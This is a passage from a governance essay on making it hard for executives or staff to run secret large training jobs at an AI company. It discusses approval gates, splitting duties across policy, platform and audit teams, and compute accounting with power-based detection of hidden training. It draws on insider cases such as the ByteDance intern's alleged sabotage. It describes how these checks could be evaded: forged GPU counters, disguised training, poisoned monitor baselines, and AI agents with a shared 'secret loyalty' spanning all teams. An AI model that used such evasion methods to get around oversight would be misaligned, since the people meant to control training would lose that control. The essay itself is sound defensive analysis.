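Nobody will read all these entries, so the system has to send alerts about the important ones. It should report a new Slurm operator, a new member of `system:masters`, a budget without a signed manifest, or any API server whose rules differ from the reviewed version. It should also send an alert if a server stops reporting, since that server could have crashed or be running under different rules.

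The hashes that the API servers publish are easy to compare, but someone who had replaced a server's software could make it report the old hash. The team that holds the logs should therefore test the approval rule directly. It could send each API server an unapproved 33-server job as a dry run, which Kubernetes checks like any other request but doesn't store. If an API server accepts the job, it isn't enforcing the rule. The test uses no GPU time, so the team could run it every few minutes.

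Alerts about rule changes should go to at least two people, including one outside the chief executive's control. A security engineer who sees that the chief executive's deputy changed a rule may assume there is a good reason, or may not want to ask.

### What access people had in past cases

Insiders have misused supercomputers and AI clusters, though few cases are public. Most of the people involved had less power than those listed in the table.

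In February 2018, Russian security officers arrested engineers who worked at the nuclear weapons center in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The engineers evidently had enough access to try. The BBC reported that the machine was meant to stay off the internet, and that the attempt to connect it alerted the center's security department. Mining is hard to hide on an isolated machine because it needs an outside connection. A secret training run may not need one, in which case network monitoring alone wouldn't reveal it.

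In 2014, the US National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to be testing the machines, but neither university had authorized any tests. The researcher had user access, not administrator access, and the schedulers ran the jobs because nothing tied the computer time to an approved program.

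#### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, in 2024 for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, accusing him of deliberately attacking its infrastructure for training language models (Insurance Journal, 2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources. ByteDance dismissed him that August.

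The court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of its claim, and ordered Tian to forfeit his internship pay. Yang (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* that the court treated his conduct as a breach of contract rather than a crime. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian admits that he interfered with another intern's jobs but disputes the scale. He says he had GPT write a program that stopped or froze them, and that he used it about five times in ten days because the intern had been stopping other people's work. Former colleagues allege that the sabotage began in March 2024 and continued until they caught him on July 30. They say his folder contained scripts that imitated hardware faults and altered timestamps to mislead auditors. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) notes that these are one side's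 claims and that Tian had not publicly responded to them.

Both accounts describe a member of a research team who could interfere with his colleagues' jobs. One of the projects stored its prepared data on a shared group server. Neither account describes him changing the scheduler's rules, and an approval requirement would not have stopped him, because the jobs he interfered with were legitimate. Stricter limits on who could change the team's files and processes might have stopped him. The allegation about timestamps, if true, is also a good reason to send logs to another team.

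#### A login to a retired cluster

The penalty was much heavier in a Beijing case, where an algorithm engineer received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system and had to pay the company more than 204,000 yuan, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, a machine-written summary, adds that the engineer logged in to a disused cluster without permission and mistakenly deleted 89 terabytes of training data. If that is correct, the company had left a working login on a cluster it had retired.

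These cases suggest that ordinary users deserve at least as much attention as administrators, but they include only people who were caught. An administrator who can edit the logs is less likely to be caught, so the lack of cases involving administrators is weak evidence that they behave better.

### Someone has to be able to repair the gate

Each of these controls depends on people who could change it. File-based policies protect the approval rule from cluster administrators, but the staff who run the API servers can edit the files. A deployment program can take over those staff's everyday work, but an engineer has to maintain the program. Any control placed on that engineer would also depend on someone who could change it.

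Making the gate impossible to change would be a risky way to escape this regress, because software has bugs, approvers leave and new chips make old limits wrong. If a faulty rule blocked every large job, the company would have to rebuild the cluster, and whoever rebuilt it could leave out the gate. Kubernetes' developers faced a smaller version of this problem. They let policies stored in files block changes to other policies because an administrator can fix a bad file on disk without using the API it blocks.

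A more practical aim is that no one can change the gate alone and unseen. Instead of placing one guard above another, the company can divide the work among three teams that check each other:

- The policy team approves changes to the rules but can't log in to the machines.
- The platform team runs the machines but can't approve a rule.
- The audit team receives the logs and tests the gate but can't change anything.

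A normal rule change needs both the policy and platform teams. Someone on the platform team might still be able to replace the software alone, because that team maintains the machines. The audit team's next test would then fail, so keeping the change secret would require an accomplice on the audit team.

If the audit team takes a day to notice an unapproved run the size of TR-208, the run will be only about 3% complete. The team must be able to have it stopped without asking the executive who ordered it.

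An executive in charge of all three teams could order each of them to cooperate, so the audit team should report to independent board members or an outside assessor. No arrangement can rule out a conspiracy among employees, but an executive who has to recruit people from three teams is more likely to ask someone who refuses and tells others.

Automation could undo the separation between the three teams without anyone noticing. If AI agents do most of the work on all three teams and run on the same model, a secret loyalty in that model could affect the rule, the machines and the tests at once. People should therefore approve rule changes with their own hardware keys, and the audit team's test should be simple enough to run without an AI model.

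Small companies may not have enough staff for three teams. They could hire an outside firm to do the audit team's job, which requires only the logs and permission to submit test jobs.

The company can also make repairs less dangerous by separating permission to make them from permission to launch jobs. An engineer restarting a broken approval service doesn't need to use 4,096 GPUs, so the emergency account can have a GPU quota of zero. Large jobs can stay in the queue until the gate is working again. The gate should then check every large job that started during the repair and alert the audit team to any without a valid approval.

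## Blocking at launch compared with counting compute afterwards

Compute accounting, which means reviewing job records after the fact, can reveal a run that bypassed the approval gate. The company compares the records with the chips it owns or rents and investigates whatever it can't explain.

Most of the recent work on compute accounting is meant to verify compliance with treaties or voluntary slowdowns, not to restrain a company's own executives. Much of it still applies, because both require checking the claims of the people who control the computers.

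### From job records to a balanced account

Suppose the example company has 100,000 H100s and balances its accounts every two weeks. In that time the GPUs provide 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million GPU-hours. The company accounts for them in four steps:

1. It collects the scheduler's records of who ran each job, on which servers and for how long. Slurm already keeps these records for its budgets.
2. It measures how busy the chips were, with the GPUs' built-in counters or with power meters.
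3. It reconciles both with a full inventory of its chips. The inventory should come from purchase orders, rental contracts and physical counts, because the scheduler lists only the machines it manages.
4. It classifies the jobs by purpose, such as training, serving customers or testing.

With invented figures, the third step might look like this:

| Where the time went | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the scheduler's records | 29,900,000 |
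| Idle, according to power readings | 1,900,000 |
| Under repair | 423,744 |
| Unexplained | 1,376,256 |
| Total | 33,600,000 |

The unexplained GPU-hours equal two weeks of use on 4,096 GPUs. A faulty logging program could have caused the gap, but so could a run the size of TR-208 that bypassed the scheduler. The company would have to find out which servers the unexplained hours belong to.

A cloud provider can do a similar check on its customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit in which the provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. The provider estimates FLOP with the hardware formula explained earlier, using a default utilization if it has no measurement. An AI company could use the provider's bills in its own compute accounts, since its staff can't edit them. But if the company rents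 a whole cluster for years, the bill shows only how many chips it had, not which were busy. The auditor also needs the bills from every provider, because a customer can spread its work among several.

The chips' own counters are less trustworthy than a bill from an outside party. H100s have no built-in way to keep a sealed log, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), and someone with enough control over the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The platform team described in the previous section would have that control.

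### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed system of compute accounting for AI companies. They want companies to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and to prove to competitors and the public that they have done so. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

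Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses. Every entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the result |
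| Internal use of models | Internal key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the company trains on the result, and any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript, and the work being monitored |

The database would leave out transcripts where the company has agreed not to retain the data.

The log's links between jobs and agents would be especially useful for enforcing approvals. If an agent working for Maria started 16 jobs of 32 servers each, the log would connect the jobs to one another and to her, even if each looked small on its own.

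The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the work using both AI and human review. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, though they acknowledge many edge cases. The company would separately estimate idle compute, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

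In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities. Most of that is research, but two percentage points go to serving customers whose conversations it later trains on. Another 19% goes to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and explain its methods and estimate its error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects that it didn't classify as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure, and the company would list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it somewhere with more serious penalties for false statements, such as a company's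 financial reports.

They don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that with further auditing measures, companies could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They concede that executives might lie, companies might classify work too generously, and employees might conspire without leadership knowing. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

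A company that only wants to enforce approvals needs to know whether a job was large, whether it had valid approval, and whether the GPUs did what the approvers agreed to. It can avoid the hardest part of this system, which is deciding whether an experiment is about safety or capabilities. Checking what the GPUs did still requires some classification, since someone could label a secret training run as customer service.

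### Checking the records against the hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declarations of compute use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules. The second is to confirm that there are no large undeclared uses, either in hidden data centers or hidden within known ones. A signed manifest like TR-208's is a declaration of compute use, and the gap in the table above might be an undeclared use.

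The operator could show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, instead of explaining every chip-hour. To rule out a hidden run the size of TR-208, the operator would have to leave fewer than 2.95 million GPU-hours unexplained over the whole period in which the run could have happened. Two fortnightly accounts that each left 1.4 million hours unexplained would together leave nearly enough for the run, even if each gap looked tolerable by itself.

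That report also proposes limiting the network connections between groups of chips. A group with slow outside connections can run models for customers but can't efficiently join a large training run. If a company limited the connections of the servers it reserves for customers, it would have fewer places to check for secret training.

The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews closer to ready. These would suit a company too, because an engineer may know that GPUs reported as idle are in use.

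#### Detecting training from outside

A company counting its own compute has an easier job than treaty inspectors, since it can usually inspect the building and the code. But it can't just look for training, because it trains models legitimately every day. It has to look for mismatches, such as servers that its records list as idle or serving customers but whose power use looks like training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that a program using only the GPUs' built-in readings could tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of GPU. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the program's accuracy fell to 43% on one kind of disguised training.

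Kimpson instead clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200. The monitoring program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is very good for one GPU. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A company could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of servers raised them together, which would probably happen during a run like TR-208. Nobody has tested this at scale, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters.

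The recordings of permitted work are a weak point because someone could train a model while the auditors are recording. The monitor may then learn to accept training, without any sign that it has failed. The audit team should therefore make the recordings itself. Testing the monitor on known training runs would expose only some of these failures.

A meter on a whole building is cheaper than a probe on each GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. The power readings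 were simulated, so readings from a real data center might be noisier.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognizing training. The energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work on A100s a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, exceeding 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% when inspectors had the most access, including the ability to rerun the declared work. This measure differs from Dean and Larsen's 6%. Power meters are therefore more useful for finding GPUs that should be idle than for counting FLOP.

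### How much training happens before a review

At 40% utilization, TR-208 would use 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP over its 30 days, or about 1.4 × 10^23 a day. If the run had no approval and bypassed the gate, the interval between reviews would determine how far it could get:

| Time before the review | Compute used, in FLOP | Share of the 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.9 × 10^21 | 0.07% |
| 1 day | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.3% |
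| 1 week | 9.8 × 10^23 | 23% |
| 2 weeks | 2.0 × 10^24 | 47% |

These figures assume that the run starts just after a review and that the auditor finds it immediately at the next one. If the auditor takes another week to check a fortnightly report, the run will be 70% complete by then.

Stopping the run doesn't undo the training already done. After two weeks, the example 70-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 4.7 trillion tokens. Someone could copy the model's checkpoint and continue training elsewhere.

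A larger run might finish before the review. With 20,000 GPUs at the same utilization, someone could complete TR-208's training in about six days. Colleagues might notice that a fifth of the GPUs were missing, but a fortnightly disclosure would come too late to stop the run.

Two weeks is a reasonable interval between public reports, since Dean and Larsen are trying to limit research that lasts for months. To detect unapproved runs, the company should compare its records at least daily and use automated alerts in between.

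### What a 6% error could hide

If Dean and Larsen's 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it comes to 6,000 of the 100,000 GPUs. That is enough for TR-208 with 1,904 GPUs to spare. At 40% utilization, 6,000 H100s would reach the company's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 49 days.

Noticing TR-208 from the company-wide total alone would require an error below 4.1%, and noticing a job just over the 256-GPU limit would require an error of about 0.26%. The problem gets worse as companies grow, since a 6% error on a million GPUs is 60,000 GPUs.

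This is a minor problem when disclosures are used for their original purpose. A company that claims to spend 15% of its compute on capabilities research but actually spends 21% has still slowed down considerably compared with spending 66%. Enforcing approvals is different because a single unapproved run can cause the harm that approval is meant to prevent.

The company can detect unapproved training much better by examining individual servers instead of the total. In the account above, 4.1% of the time was unexplained, so an auditor who accepted any gap under 6% would pass it. Faulty logging would be a likely explanation if the missing hours were scattered across 100,000 GPUs, but the auditor should suspect a training run if they all came from the same 512 servers for two weeks.

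*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar argument about treaties. It says that totals, such as the share of compute used for training, are not enough to expose covert development, and that verifiers need tamper-evident records of individual jobs.

### The case for each control

| | Approval gate | Compute accounting |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Large jobs submitted to the scheduler without valid approval | Unexplained use of any chip in the inventory, including jobs that bypassed the scheduler |
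| When | Before the job starts | Seconds to weeks afterwards |
| Cost to research | Waiting for approvers, needless reviews, and outages that block launches | Labelling jobs, installing sensors and answering auditors' questions, with little delay |
| Who can defeat it | People who can change the gate or start jobs elsewhere, or enough dishonest approvers | People who can alter the records, mislabel work or ignore the findings |

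The main argument for blocking is that it works before there is a model to steal or misuse. Blocking also means that an executive who wants a secret run must persuade people to approve it or help bypass the check. If the scheduler only counts compute afterwards, the run continues unless someone notices it and is willing to confront the executive. Many employees would hesitate to do that, especially if the run was half finished and had cost millions of dollars.

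But a gate can check only what the team declares before the job starts. The digests described earlier make it hard to substitute other code or data, but they can't cover what a model will generate during reinforcement learning or what an engineer will do in a live session. The gate also misses jobs that are below its threshold or run outside the scheduler.

Accounting is better in all these cases because it is based on what the chips did. A reviewer can add up small jobs, ask why an approved run used twice the expected power, or find GPUs that are busy when the scheduler lists them as free. The researcher who mined bitcoins on two universities' supercomputers ran ordinary jobs, so a review of what the jobs were for might have exposed the scheme. Accounting also rarely delays honest work. If a reviewer wrongly suspects an experiment, the team has to answer some questions, but if the gate wrongly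 blocks it, the team has to wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if companies only delay large training runs, their researchers will keep improving algorithms in the meantime, and progress could come in a sudden burst once the runs go ahead. An approval gate for large jobs has this problem too, because it doesn't stop researchers from running smaller experiments. Counting compute afterwards would at least show how much those experiments used.

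If a company could have only one of the two, the gate would protect better against a secret frontier model. Even a daily review would let a run go on for hours, and someone would have to be brave enough to act on it. But a company with only a gate would have no good way of knowing whether every large job went through it. Lifland similarly argues that rules requiring approval before training work only if there is no unverified compute on which someone could train anyway.

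### Using accounting to test the gate

Google's check on Borg already combines a test at launch with a daily comparison of running jobs against current policies. An AI company could go further and match three lists every day: the approvals, the scheduler's jobs, and the GPUs that the meters show to be busy. Each kind of mismatch would need a different response:

| What the audit team finds | What may have happened | What to do |
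|---|---|---|
| A large job without valid approval | The gate failed, or someone used the emergency override | Stop the job and check the gate |
| Busy GPUs with no job in the records | Someone bypassed the scheduler, or the logging broke | Disconnect the servers from the network and inspect them |
| An approved job with different code or too many GPU-hours | Someone changed the job after it started, or the gate missed the difference | Pause the job and ask the approvers |
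| Many small jobs with the same data or starting weights | Someone split up a large run | Add them together and require approval for the total |

The gate makes this comparison easier. A signed manifest gives the auditors the job's program, data and maximum size before it starts, so they don't have to work out its purpose from scratch. If only approved jobs may use more than 32 servers, the auditors can concentrate on a few large runs and treat any other large group of busy GPUs as suspicious.

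Someone also needs the authority to respond. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification systems that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That is sensible for punishing an employee or for irreversible actions such as deleting a model. It would be too slow for pausing a job, which any one member of the audit team should be able to do.

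The company can test the accounting too. The audit team could occasionally start a harmless job on 33 servers, bypassing the scheduler, without warning the people who review the records. The time until someone reports the job is a better guide to detection time than the official review schedule. If the report takes nine days, a real run like TR-208 could be 30% complete before anyone tried to stop it.
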